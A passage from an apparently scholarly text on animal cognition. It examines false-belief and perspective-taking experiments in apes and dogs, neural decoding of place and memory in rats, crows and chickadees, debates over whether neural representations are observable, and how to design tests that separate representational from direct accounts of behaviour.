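The attention explanation could be rescued if one group had watched the film differently. Kano and colleagues checked this and found that both groups had looked equally at the barrier and at the moves. The simple rule about where people last faced a thing fails because the man did exactly the same in front of both groups. Only the third explanation still competes with mind-reading, and an ape using it would have to go through something like these steps:

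1. When objects went behind this barrier, I could (or could not) still see them.
2. So a line from someone's eyes passes (or does not pass) through it, although it looks opaque from here.
3. The last time a clear line ran from his eyes to the object, it was in the first box.
4. People search for things in such places.

As with the ravens, a mind-reader would need nearly all of these steps. Kano and colleagues think that an ape capable of the first two has at least learned how a barrier affects its own view and applied that knowledge to somebody else. A sceptic can reply, as with the buckets, that the ape learned only that lines of sight pass through the cloth.

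The two groups of apes watched the same film but looked in different places, so the light from the screen can't explain the difference, which came from an earlier encounter with some cloth. On the direct view, the apes would have learned to perceive the barrier differently. But the film also gave them no opportunity for action, since they got juice wherever they looked. Even if the sceptic is right about mind-reading, the apes must have kept a record of what the barrier did and which box the object had been in before the man hid.

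### Belief, or the last place seen

The film tests only false beliefs about where something is. On Butterfill and Apperly's account, an animal could pass by tracking where another individual last encountered, or "registered", an object. Registering works like a belief about location, but it can't represent a mistake about what an object is. Suppose a block is blue on one side and red on the other, and someone who sees each side at a different time concludes that there are two blocks. An animal that only tracks where others registered objects should not be able to predict what this person will do. Kano and colleagues propose testing false beliefs about identity next.

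Related experiments suggest that chimpanzees have a limited understanding of how things look to others. In *Differing views*, a chimpanzee and a competitor chose between two food sticks of the same length, one of which looked longer from the competitor's side. At first the chimpanzees seemed to predict that the competitor would take the longer-looking stick. But they also found that stick more attractive themselves, so they might have assumed that the competitor shared their preference. When the researchers changed the set-up to remove this preference, the chimpanzees no longer took the competitor's mistaken view into account, although six-year-old children did.

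*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025) also reports a failure. Chimpanzees saw a virtual gorilla and a virtual elephant take one type of prey and leave another. In two experiments, they showed no sign of using this to choose prey that the competitor would not take. The second experiment was simpler and had more frequent rewards during training, in case the first had been too confusing. The chimpanzees may be unable to represent preferences that differ from their own, or they may pay little attention to what others like.

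### Dogs that remember a screen but do not apply it

Dogs watch people closely, so they are good candidates for the same kind of test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* describes two experiments in which dogs learned that one of two coloured tunnels contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. The dogs later waited where they could see the tunnels but not the screens.

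The first experiment began with a test of whether the dogs remembered which tunnel they could see through. An experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises, and 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see her through. When she then looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket, the dogs followed her gaze equally often whichever screen was in the way. They did not use their memory of the tunnels to judge what she could see.

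In the second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal food that the experimenter had forbidden. She hid behind a curtain, where she could see one plate through the transparent screen. The dogs did not prefer the other plate. They hesitated longer before stealing when she was in the room, so they had not forgotten about her. But nothing happened to a dog that took the visible food first, and most dogs went on to eat both pieces. They had little reason to be careful, so the failure does not prove that dogs lack the ability.

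### Carrots behind a curtain

Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Canine perspective taking*, adapted the raven experiment for dogs. A curtain with a window in the middle divided a room. During an exploration phase, an experimenter sat behind the curtain chopping carrots while the dog ate from a plate on one side of the room and then from a plate on the other. The dog could see her through the window from the first plate but not from the second. She later put sausage on both plates and told the dog not to take it.

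In the test, the experimenter baited the plates and left. A loudspeaker near her table played either the sound of chopping or street noise, and the blindfolded owner let the dog go. Each dog had a single trial.

| Sound | Dogs | Went first to the plate out of her view |
|---|---|---|
| Chopping | 36 | 28 (78%) |
| Street noise | 37 | 20 (54%) |

The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.028). The hidden plate was also closer to the chopping, so the dogs were not simply keeping away from the person they heard. But the sound may have attracted them because they associated chopping with food. Huber and colleagues think this unlikely, since dogs drawn by the sound should have gone to the window to look.

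Huber and colleagues recruited 108 dogs and included 73 in the analysis. They chose breeds that seemed likely to do well, and excluded dogs that were too obedient to steal or too disobedient to wait. This selection was necessary for the test to work, but the percentages may not apply to dogs in general.

The researchers also can't say whether the dogs took the experimenter's perspective. A dog might reason that she can see the plate from which it saw her, or it might follow a rule about its own view, that people interfere where it can see them. That rule would work here because the dog could see the experimenter only from the plate she could see. It would also have worked with the tunnels, since a transparent screen lets both sides see, so it doesn't explain why dogs passed this test and failed the other. The window also stayed in place during the test, so the dogs could still have used the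 layout of the room to tell which plate was exposed. Playing the chopping sound with the window covered would show whether the window mattered.

### Beside the evidence from jays and ravens

Both groups of apes in Kano's experiment watched the same film, whereas a raven can see an open peephole and follow a rule about it. If the result holds up, it shows that an ape's own experience of a barrier changes what it expects someone else behind that barrier to do.

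The evidence from ravens is better in other respects. All nine birds hurried when the peephole was open, whereas the apes' result depends on how long 30 of them looked at two boxes. The ravens were also protecting their own food, while the apes only watched a film. An ape's gaze may show what it expects without showing that it can use that expectation to decide what to do, and apes have mostly failed false-belief tests that require a choice.

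The apes' result is harder than the jays' to explain as a learned expectation about other animals' behaviour. Jays that had been thieves could have learned from stealing that food disappears, but five minutes in front of a cloth barrier could have taught the apes only what the barrier hides, not where people search.

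## What brain recordings can and cannot settle

Experiments on behaviour don't directly show what goes on inside an animal. Neuroscientists can now record from hundreds of neurons while an animal remembers a colour, waits for a set time or hides a seed. If they could see a representation in these recordings, nobody would have to infer one from behaviour.

Webb's cricket robot is a reason to interpret brain recordings cautiously. A researcher recording from its simulated neurons could have decoded the robot's "preferences" from a signal the robot never used.

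### Reading a place from a brain

The hippocampus is a part of the brain that mammals and birds need for remembering places. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in one or a few spots. Different cells fire in different spots, so researchers can work out where an animal is from the firing of many cells alone. They call this decoding.

They start by recording the cells while the animal explores, and note how often each cell fires in each place. They then take a short stretch of new activity and ask which place would make it most likely. Suppose cell *i* fires at an average rate *f*ᵢ(*x*) when the animal is at place *x*, and it has just fired *n*ᵢ times in τ seconds. A common method gives each place the probability

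$$P(x \mid n) \;\propto\; P(x)\prod_i f_i(x)^{\,n_i}\, e^{-\tau f_i(x)}$$

where *P*(*x*) is how likely the place was beforehand. The method treats the cells as firing independently, with random variation around their averages. For example, one cell might fire 8 times a second at a feeder and twice a second at a door, while another fires once a second at the feeder and 5 times at the door. If the first cell fires 6 times in a second and the second fires twice, the feeder is about 22 times as likely as the door.

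While a rat runs about, its place cells mostly track where it is. This does not yet show a representation in the strict sense, because the floor and walls are acting on the rat's senses throughout. Stronger evidence comes from cells that fire for a place where the rat is not. This activity often comes in bursts lasting about a tenth of a second, but similar bursts occur during sleep, so the rat may not be doing anything with them.

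### Moving through a room without walking

Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, tested whether rats could produce this activity on purpose. They held each rat in a harness on top of a large ball, with a virtual arena projected around it. The rat could turn freely. The experiment had three steps:

1. For about 40 minutes, the rat ran on the ball to reach a tall marker in the arena. When it got there it received a drink, and the marker moved somewhere else.
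2. The researchers used the recordings from this period to train a decoder, a neural network that estimated the rat's position from its hippocampal activity.
3. They disconnected the ball. From then on, the view moved towards whatever place the decoder read from the rat's brain, and running had no effect.

To reach the marker, the rat now had to produce the activity that went with places it had not yet reached. Three rats did this and a fourth failed. The three took about 15 seconds per trial on average, compared with 7 seconds when they ran, and decoding accounted for a few of the extra seconds. To check that they were aiming at the marker, the researchers shuffled the marker positions and found that the same routes would have taken far longer to reach them. The rats often ran on the disconnected ball out of habit, but they stayed still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the marker in all 10.

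In another task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and its hippocampal activity moved an object instead. The rat got a drink for as long as the object touched the marker. The same three rats succeeded, keeping the decoded place within about 15 to 19 centimetres of the marker on average. They sometimes held the object at the marker for many seconds without moving the ball. One of the three could not see the object, so the drink was its only sign of success.

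The rats needed only a few sessions of practice, the marker kept moving, and the firing patterns resembled those the same cells had produced when the rat was actually at the corresponding place. This is good evidence that the rats were drawing on what they had learned about the arena, rather than just learning to produce whatever firing pattern earned a drink.

It is weaker evidence about absent things, because the marker was always in view. A follower of Degenaar and Myin could say that the rat was only re-enacting its approach to something it could see.

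### A place behind a wall

Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, tested rats with the goal out of sight. Two arms led off a central box with opaque walls. In each session, the rat first explored both arms for 10 to 15 minutes. It then had to stay near a reward port in the box, from which it could see only the beginnings of the arms.

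Every 6 milliseconds, a computer decoded a place from activity in the rat's hippocampus. If more than 40 per cent of the decoded probability fell in the last 25 centimetres of the target arm, and little of it fell in the box or at the end of the other arm, a tone sounded. The rat then had three seconds to poke its nose into the port for milk. The researchers switched the target arm every three days without signalling to the rat which arm it was.

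All six rats earned the maximum of 75 rewards in at least some sessions. Activity that went with the end of the target arm was about twice as common when it earned the reward as it had been earlier, when the researchers rewarded the same rats for turning their heads towards an arm. The increase was significant in five of the six rats. Activity for the near end of the same arm did not increase. In 65 to 75 per cent of the rewarded events, the decoded place was the target alone or jumped straight to it, and in only 1 to 4 per cent did it travel down the arm. If the sight of the arm's entrance had prompted the activity, the entrance should have been decoded first, which happened in at most a fifth of events.

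The rats' control was not perfectly specific. Over the weeks, activity linked to the end of the other arm also became more common, perhaps because that arm repeatedly became the target. Even so, the rats could produce activity linked to a place they could not see, with nothing in the box to specify it.

Neither experiment tested whether such a state can be wrong. A rat in the box that produces the pattern for the end of the left arm has not made a mistake, since nothing suggests that it thinks it is there. If the target is the right arm, the rat gets no milk, but that doesn't mean it has misrepresented the maze.

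### Colours and waiting times in crows

Working memory tasks are better suited to studying error, because the animal has to report something that is no longer present. In birds, the recordings come mostly from the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area at the back of the forebrain that researchers compare to the prefrontal cortex of mammals. Their anatomy is very different, since birds lack a layered cortex.

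Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, gave two carrion crows a task designed for monkeys. Each crow saw two to five coloured squares on a screen, then a blank screen for about a second. When the squares came back, one had changed colour, and the crow had to pick it. The crow had to keep its gaze centred until the squares came back, so it could not store the answer by staring at one spot.

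The crows were right about 96 per cent of the time when the changed square was the only one on its side of the screen, 78 per cent when there were two on that side, and 58 per cent when there were three. Extra squares on the other side lowered their accuracy only slightly. Monkeys show the same pattern, and their capacity is close to the crows' estimated capacity of about three squares.

Of the 362 neurons, 94 carried information about a colour during the blank delay. Their responses to different colours became less distinct as the number of squares on a side increased. Hahn and colleagues explain this by divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales down a neuron's response. In a simple version, the response to two squares is the average of the responses to each alone. If a neuron fires 20 times a second for red and 10 for blue, and a second square alone would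 make it fire 15 times, adding that square gives 17.5 and 12.5, which halves the gap between red and blue. Models of monkey memory use the same operation, so two brains that evolved separately for some 320 million years seem to work in a similar way.

When the crows chose wrongly with two or three squares on a side, their neurons had carried some information about the colour while the squares were visible, but none during the delay. When the crows chose correctly, the information persisted after the squares disappeared. The errors therefore look more like forgetting than misrepresenting. A clearer case of misrepresentation would be activity that stood for the wrong colour, followed by a choice that matched it.

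Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder (2025), in *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow's telencephalon*, tested two crows on time intervals, which cannot be seen. The crows learned to keep their heads in position for at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds after a signal. A red square and a ring both meant 1.5 seconds, a blue square and a triangle meant 3, and a green square and a plus sign meant 6. The crows' most common waits were slightly too long, which makes sense because leaving early lost them the reward. Their waits varied more when the required time was longer, with a spread of about 0.3 seconds for the shortest interval and about 1.3 for the longest. Both birds often gave up on the 6-second trials almost immediately, perhaps to get a quicker reward on another trial.

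The researchers recorded 409 neurons, and 238 of them fired differently depending on how long the crow had to wait, whichever kind of signal it had seen. A decoder trained only on trials with the coloured squares identified the wait on about 89 per cent of trials with the white shapes, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. This is close to what Clark and Toribio meant by an abstract target. A blue square and a triangle share no physical feature that means "three seconds", so something in the crow had to link them. The experiment tested waits of seconds, so it does not show how a jay judges that its worms are five days old.

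### A pattern for each hidden seed

Recordings from a bird that stores food are more relevant to the jays. Applegate and Aronov (2022), in *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds*, tested black-capped chickadees in an arena with 64 small holes in the floor, each covered by a rubber flap that hid its contents. The birds had favourite areas and tended to search near where they had just been. After allowing for both habits, the researchers found that the birds also remembered which holes held seeds. They avoided those holes when hiding more food and went to them when looking for it. Millikan's simplest representations, which both describe a situation and direct one response to it, do not easily explain how the same memory can lead a bird away from a hole at one time and towards it at another.

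Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024), in *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, recorded from the hippocampus of five chickadees in a similar arena with 128 holes. More than half of the neurons were place cells. Whenever a bird hid a seed, most of the excitatory neurons fell silent and a few fired in strong bursts. A different set fired for each hole, even for holes about 5 centimetres apart, where place-cell activity is very similar. The researchers call this extra pattern a barcode.

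The barcode returned when the bird came back for the seed. The table shows how closely the activity at different moments resembled the barcode from hiding a seed. A score of 1 is the typical similarity between two ordinary visits to the same hole.

| What the bird was doing | At the same hole | At a neighbouring hole |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the seed out | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Lifting the flap and leaving the contents alone | 1.6 | 0.17 |
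| Landing without lifting the flap | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Hiding a seed and taking one out involve similar movements in the same place, so the barcode might only have reflected handling the flap at that hole. To test this, Chettih and colleagues compared the barcodes from several times a bird hid a seed in the same hole. The barcodes were similar but not identical, and they diverged more with each new seed than with time. When the bird took a seed out, its brain activity best matched the barcode from the most recent hiding, even if that was 45 minutes earlier.

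The chickadee recordings bear on whether a jay remembers a past event or, as Zentall suggests, only the present condition of a hiding place. If the birds' brains had stored only that a site held a seed, the barcode could have been the same for every cache there. It changed with each event, which favours memory of the event, though the evidence comes from another species and covers about an hour.

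### Whether the pattern guides the search

A bird could remember a hidden seed in several ways. In free recall, it would think of the seed while somewhere else and then go to it. In cued recall, seeing the hiding place would bring back the memory of what happened there. With familiarity alone, it would recognize the place but recall nothing that had happened there. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, comment that the chickadee results fit cued recall better than free recall. The barcode appears only once the bird has reached the hole, too late to have guided it there.

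In *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, Smulders had earlier concluded that coal tits, relatives of chickadees, rely mainly on familiarity, but he left the question open for scrub jays. A match between one retrieval and one particular hiding requires more than familiarity, which is partly why Smulders and Cheng now favour cued recall.

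They also explain why the recordings cannot settle the matter. Chettih and colleagues aligned their data to the bird's arrival and averaged over many events, which would have hidden a barcode that appeared earlier but at a different moment each time. The holes were also so close together that a chickadee could see all of them from anywhere in the arena, whereas wild marsh tits leave at least two metres between neighbouring stores. Smulders and Cheng propose checking whether the barcode reappears in the 20 seconds or so before each retrieval, ideally while the bird is looking elsewhere. Chettih and colleagues agree that they have not shown the barcode to be the general mechanism of recall.

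Cued recall fits the direct view better than free recall does, because the surroundings prompt the bird. But the surroundings don't show which hole holds a seed, since all the holes look alike and the flap hides the seed. The barcode from an earlier visit begins to return about a quarter of a second before the beak touches the flap, when the bird cannot yet see what is underneath.

Fang, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*, show what such patterns might be good for. Two of the chickadee researchers, Chettih and Dmitriy Aronov, also worked on this model. It simulates a network of neurons whose activity follows

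$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -g(x)\,v + rJx + p$$

Here *v* stands for the neurons' voltages and *x* for their firing rates, which equal the voltages when those are positive and are zero otherwise. The input *p* depends on where the bird is, and *J* holds the connections between neurons, which start out random. The term *g* keeps the total activity within bounds. When the bird only visits a hole, *r* is 0 and the network passes on the place input. When it hides a seed or looks for one, *r* is 1, and the random connections scramble the input so that neighbouring holes produce very different patterns.

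Connections between neurons that are active together then strengthen, linking the scrambled pattern to the place and to a signal for the seed. When the bird returns, the place input alone can bring back the whole pattern, including the part for the seed. Without the scrambling, memories of neighbouring holes would interfere because their place inputs are similar.

Like Webb's robot, the model shows only what would be enough. Nobody has yet tested whether chickadees use their barcodes like this.

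### From decoding to use

An information-theory argument shows how much behaviour can establish before anyone opens a skull. As Thomson and Piccinini (2018) note in *Neural Representations Observed*, if a stimulus *X* affects a later action *Z* only through some inner state *Y*, then

$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; I(X;Z)$$

where *I* measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a crow has to report which of two equally likely colours it saw before a delay, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. Its choices then carry about 0.53 bits about the colour, so its inner state during the delay must carry at least that much. The argument fails if the crow can keep the answer outside its nervous system, for instance in its posture, which is why the control on where the crows looked matters. Once an experiment has closed off such routes, recordings are not needed to show that the information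 is inside. They can show where it is and what form it takes.

Carrying information about a stimulus is only the weakest sense of representing it, and recordings can mislead us about stronger senses. A decoder uses any relation between neural activity and the stimulus that helps it predict the stimulus, including relations that the rest of the brain ignores. Researchers also give the decoder the correct answers during training, which the animal's other neurons don't get.

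An animal's errors give some evidence that it uses the brain activity being recorded. In Johnston and colleagues' study, a decoder trained on correct trials told the 1.5-second and 3-second waits apart 94 per cent of the time on new correct trials. On trials where the crow left too late, it was right only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the activity helps guide the crow's behaviour. But a lapse in attention might both disrupt the activity and make the crow leave late, without the disruption causing the delay. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that a firm causal claim needs experiments that damage the area or switch its neurons on and off with light.

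Interventions of this kind are stronger evidence than correlations, though some are too coarse to help. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* cites work in which chickadees became worse at finding their stored food after researchers inactivated the hippocampus. This shows that the birds need the hippocampus, but not that they need the barcodes, because the inactivation also silenced the place cells. In the rat experiments, the researchers' computer linked brain activity to movement or milk, so the experiments show that rats can produce the activity, but not what it normally does for them.

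A more precise intervention would switch on the pattern for one place and see whether the animal acts as if that place mattered. Coulter and colleagues mention earlier work in which artificially activating the pattern for a distant place was enough to produce behaviour associated with that place. This is the best kind of evidence that a brain uses a pattern, but Ramsey's complaint about relays still applies, since stimulating a nerve to the leg also produces a movement and nobody concludes that the nerve represents anything. The evidence would be stronger if the same pattern led to different actions depending on what the animal was trying to do, as the chickadees' memory does when they switch from hiding food to searching for it. Nobody has yet shown that barcodes are responsible for that switch.

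Recordings would help even less with the question of other minds, because the logical problem also applies to neural data. Suppose a raven had a neuron that fired whenever a rival could see the raven's food. The neuron would also fire whenever a clear line ran from the rival's eyes to the food, and decoding its activity could not show which of the two it represented. Researchers would have to vary the situation and watch how the neuron and the raven responded, as they already do in experiments that record only the raven's behavior.

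### Whether anyone has observed a representation

Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons, not just things scientists suppose to exist. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini writes that nineteenth-century neuroscientists introduced representations as unobserved entities, but that their successors developed ways to measure them.

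Thomson and Piccinini don't discuss place cells, but the philosopher William Bechtel (2016) makes a related point about them. He argues that researchers set out to discover what these cells represent and how the brain uses those representations in navigation, so calling the activity a representation is part of their explanation. Egan, by contrast, thinks such talk is only a useful gloss. Bechtel describes the scientists' commitments well, but those commitments could be false.

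In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson distinguishes two arguments that representations are no longer posits, one from observation and one from manipulation, and rejects their conclusion. The two arguments are not equally strong. A recording shows spikes and their correlation with places, but calling the spikes a representation requires a further claim about what they do for the animal. Many scientists seem to recognize this, given how few of those in Favela and Machery's survey would say outright that a piece of brain activity "represents" a picture. Manipulation can test the claim about what the spikes do, because it shows what changes when the activity changes.

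Facchin goes further. Facchin (2023), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has observed a structural representation, the map-like kind, in the brain. He borrows four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski:

- The inner state resembles its target in structure.
- The resemblance guides what the system does.
- It can do so when the target is not acting on the system.
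- The system can detect its own errors.

Facchin looks for states that meet these conditions in single neurons, in the maps that neurons form across the brain's surface, and in the activity patterns of whole populations, and finds none. One obstacle is that each part of a structural representation has to stand for a single part of the target. A road map would break this rule if the same dot meant both Paris and Rome. Individual place cells can break it too, because one cell may fire in several locations.

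Resemblance is easier to find in whole populations of neurons. In the chickadees, holes that were closer together had more similar activity patterns, so distances between patterns partly match distances on the floor. The rats' activity for the unseen arm suggests that such patterns can occur when the animal is elsewhere. It is harder to show that the resemblance guides the animal. Coulter's rats mostly jumped straight to the end of the arm, which they could have done using a separate label for each place, without representing the layout.

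Barcodes seem to be labels of this kind. The barcodes of neighbouring holes are no more alike than those of distant ones, so they don't resemble the layout of the floor and would not be structural representations on Facchin's conditions. Yet if Fang and colleagues are right, a barcode helps the bird recall where the seed is, as a cloakroom ticket retrieves a coat without looking like it. A barcode could then meet the strict definition used for the jays without being a map. To show that place cells work as a map, researchers would have to distort the layout of the patterns and find that the animal's mistakes match the distortion, as in the example of the bat whose map has one hill in the wrong place.

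## How to design a test that one side could fail

To test two accounts of an animal against each other, researchers need a situation in which the accounts predict different behaviour, and they need to write down both predictions before the animal acts. Distorting the animal's place-cell patterns would be one way to do this, and the same method works without electrodes.

In an invented example, a pig stands at a gate and watches a farmer drop apples into one of ten lidded troughs set in a ring around a yard. An hour later the farmer opens the gate, and the pig walks straight to the right trough. One researcher thinks the pig kept a record of which trough the farmer filled. Another, a follower of Gibson, thinks it needed no record because the yard still held enough information to guide it. The apples smell, the farmer left boot prints, and he fills the next trough clockwise every morning.

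### Morgan's canon

Many comparative psychologists would begin by asking which account is simpler. They would be following the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that we must not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, used to open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Tony seemed to understand latches, but he might only have linked that movement with getting out.

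Morgan allowed higher explanations when there was appropriate evidence for them, as Fitzpatrick points out in *Against Morgan's Canon*. Morgan also denied that his canon favoured simplicity. He thought it was usually simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as one would explain a person's, and he warned that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth.

Most later readers have nonetheless treated the canon as a preference for simple explanations, and the philosopher Elliott Sober has shown why that fails. Suppose humans and chimpanzees solve a problem in similar ways. If chimpanzees use a less sophisticated process, their minds are simpler but evolution must have produced two mechanisms, whereas a process shared by both species need have evolved only once, in a common ancestor. The canon gives no reason to prefer one kind of simplicity over the other.

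In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris lists nine definitions of "simpler" in comparative psychology, some of which contradict each other. For example, associative learning counts as simpler if that means more widespread among animals, but not if it means needing less experience. Both researchers in the yard could therefore claim to have the simpler account. The direct account needs no stored record, but the pig must have learned about smells, boot prints and the farmer's routine. The representational account needs a stored record but very little practice.

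Morgan's own argument for the canon may be better than its reputation. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace it to two of his assumptions. He thought that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour gives no reason to think the higher one evolved. The argument depends on both assumptions, and Clatterbuck and Sober do not set out to defend the canon itself.

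### Winning by default

Researchers often treat the explanation they consider simpler as the null hypothesis and keep it until someone disproves it. In comparative psychology, that explanation is usually associative learning. Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, surveyed 210 researchers and found that over 70 per cent endorsed Morgan's canon, though many added reservations.

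A default like this can bias a field. An experiment on six animals will often miss an ability they have, and if association is the default, the miss counts as evidence for association. Researchers also tend not to test the default explanation. As Fitzpatrick notes, Gallistel has long argued that the traditional models of association cannot explain even the results of standard conditioning experiments, yet sceptics still turn to them first.

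Fitzpatrick's best example is Karl von Frisch, who needed decades to show that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. Throughout that time, a simpler explanation was available, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would not have discovered the dance language if he had accepted this explanation at the start.

The researchers in the 2021 survey often said that their studies had gone unpublished because the results were negative or inconclusive. The published record therefore probably contains too many successes, even though reviewers demand more of anyone who explains a success by something cleverer than association.

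Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls evidentialism, under which researchers endorse an explanation only if the evidence supports it better than the alternatives, whether those are higher or lower. They can still use background knowledge, for example to doubt without an experiment that a fruit fly thinks about its own thoughts. But such knowledge should affect how likely an explanation seems before the experiment, and the results should be able to change that likelihood.

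### What a pass is worth

How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under each account. Let *R* be the account on which the pig keeps a record and *D* the direct account, and assume that one of them is true. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid \text{pass})}{P(D\mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid R)}{P(\text{pass}\mid D)}$$

As an invented example, suppose the two accounts seem equally likely at first, and that a pig with a record would go to the correct trough 80 per cent of the time, since pigs get distracted. On an ordinary morning, a pig without a record might manage 60 per cent by using smell and the farmer's routine. If the pig goes to the correct trough, the probability of *R* then rises from 50 per cent to only about 57.

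Now suppose the experimenters take out the apples, rake the yard and have the farmer fill the troughs in random order. If the direct account has named the right cues, the pig should have to guess among ten troughs and pass 10 per cent of the time. A pass now raises the probability of *R* to about 89 per cent.

| Chance of a pass on the direct account | Probability of a record after a pass | Probability of a record after a failure |
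|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 10% | 89% | 18% |

A pass in the harder version multiplies the odds in favour of a record by eight, so a sceptic who began by thinking the direct account four times as likely should now think a record twice as likely.

With several pigs the contrast is greater. If four of six pigs pass the harder version, the odds are about 200 to 1 in favour of a record. If four of six pass on an ordinary morning, the result slightly favours the direct account, which predicts 3.6 passes, over a record, which predicts 4.8. A researcher who reports only that four of six pigs succeeded has left out which version they took, the detail readers most need.

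Both sides must state their accounts precisely before the test. We can't work out how likely a pig is to pass from the claim that it "was attuned to something in the yard". The claim that it "remembers" is no better unless it specifies how long and how accurately.

Research on food-hiding birds shows how easily two accounts can agree. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes two computer models. In both, the bird has hunger levels and a memory that links each food to where it buried it. To decide where to bury food next, the bird in one model compares its present situation with a list of dated memories of earlier searches. The bird in the other keeps no such list. Instead, a good search strengthens its preference for a tray and a bad one weakens it.

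According to Voudouris, both models explain the results of 28 experiments, so those results give little reason to prefer either one. But because Brea and colleagues also coded the experimental procedures, researchers can run both models through a planned experiment and see whether their predictions differ before testing any birds.

Voudouris thinks simplicity is still useful for coming up with rival explanations. In 2020, after researchers reported two puffins apparently scratching themselves with sticks, others looked for simpler explanations than tool use and suggested that the birds were playing or gathering nest material. These explanations are worth testing, but their simplicity does not make them true.

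### Remove the cues or make the animal wait

The most direct test for a stored record is to take away everything else that could guide the animal. In the yard, experimenters would remove the apples, fit new lids and rake the ground. They would keep the pig in a windowless stall for the hour so that it could not stay facing the right trough, then let it back in through a different gate.

The pig might then fail only because the stall and the new gate had confused it. To check this, the experimenters could sometimes leave the apples in plain view in an open trough. If a pig cannot find apples it can see after the same handling, we can infer little about its memory from its failures with closed troughs.

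Changing the length of the wait can also separate the accounts. If the pig follows a lingering smell, it should do worse after a windy hour than after a still one. If it relies on memory, it should do worse as the wait gets longer, whatever the weather. The waits should differ by whole days, because a pig may be hungrier or sleepier at some times of day. Clayton and Dickinson's jays waited either four hours or 124, and *Time in mind* explains that these waits differ by exactly five days, so daily rhythms could not account for the difference in the birds' behavior. For the pig, the waits could be one hour and 25 hours.

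This kind of test allows only one or two trials per pig, because a pig that keeps finding empty troughs will learn that the test never provides food and stop trying.

### Change the routine

Researchers can remove a cue to see whether the animal needs it, or change the cue to see whether the animal follows it. Changing the cue is the fairest test of a direct account, because the account's defenders choose which cue is tested.

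Suppose one side says that a pig finds food by following the farmer's routine, and the other says that it keeps a record of which trough he filled. To test this, the farmer fills the next trough clockwise each morning for 30 mornings. On the 31st, while the pig watches, he crosses the yard and fills a trough on the far side. A pig that follows the routine should walk to the next trough clockwise, whereas a pig with a record should cross the yard. The experimenters could also raise some pigs with a farmer who has no routine. If pigs are good at this task because of a regular routine, these pigs should be bad at it.

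A human experimenter may overlook the cue an animal uses. Matsui and Hata (2025), in *On the significance of biogenic approach in comparative cognition*, recommend starting from an animal's body and way of life instead of from a human ability. Their examples include research on New Caledonian crows, whose straight beaks and wide field of binocular vision help them hold a stick steady and see its tip. For a pig, the obvious place to start is the snout, so a test that hides apples from view but ignores their smell is designed around human senses instead of the pig's.

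### Look at the mistakes

Two accounts may predict the same number of successes but different failures. A pig with a slightly blurred record should often miss by one trough. A pig that is guessing should make only about 22 per cent of its mistakes that way, since two of the nine wrong troughs are next to the right one. A pig that follows a drifting smell should miss downwind. A pig that confuses today with yesterday should go to yesterday's trough, but the experimenters can tell this from a blurred record only if the farmer has given up his routine, since otherwise yesterday's trough is always next to today's.

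The experimenters could also fill more troughs. Remembering four filled troughs should be harder than remembering one, whereas a pig that sniffs its way to food should find some more easily when more troughs contain it.

*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* also recommends studying how animals succeed and fail at tasks, and gives a reason not to rely on scores alone. In a study of 200 pheasant chicks, birds that did well on one foraging task did not consistently do well on two others, which suggests that the scores mainly reflected motivation. A pig that isn't hungry will score badly too, but its mistakes should not cluster on one side of the right trough.

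### Move the problem somewhere new

After weeks in the yard, a pig might have learned a skill that works only there. To find out, the experimenters could take the pig to a wood without the yard's lids, ring of troughs, farmer or routine. There, a stranger would hide turnips under one of ten logs while the pig watched from a trailer. Only the first attempt should count, because by the second the pig has had some practice.

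If the pig's success depended on things peculiar to the yard, it should now be guessing. If it keeps a record of wherever it sees food go, it should do about as well as before. A defender of the direct view might answer that the pig has a general skill of going to where food disappeared. That may be true, but with the turnips gone and after an hour's wait, the pig could not use that skill to choose which log to turn over. The new setting therefore tests the direct view best when the cues are also removed.

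Testing an animal in a new place helps less with mind-reading, because the same logical problem arises there. Success would exclude only rules too narrow to apply in the new place.

### Few animals, tested again and again

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong answer if the sample is small. Suppose a study finds an effect with a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the study measured the effect exactly right, a repeat with the same number of animals has only about an even chance of being significant. The odds are usually worse, because journals are more likely to publish significant results, which tend to overestimate effects.

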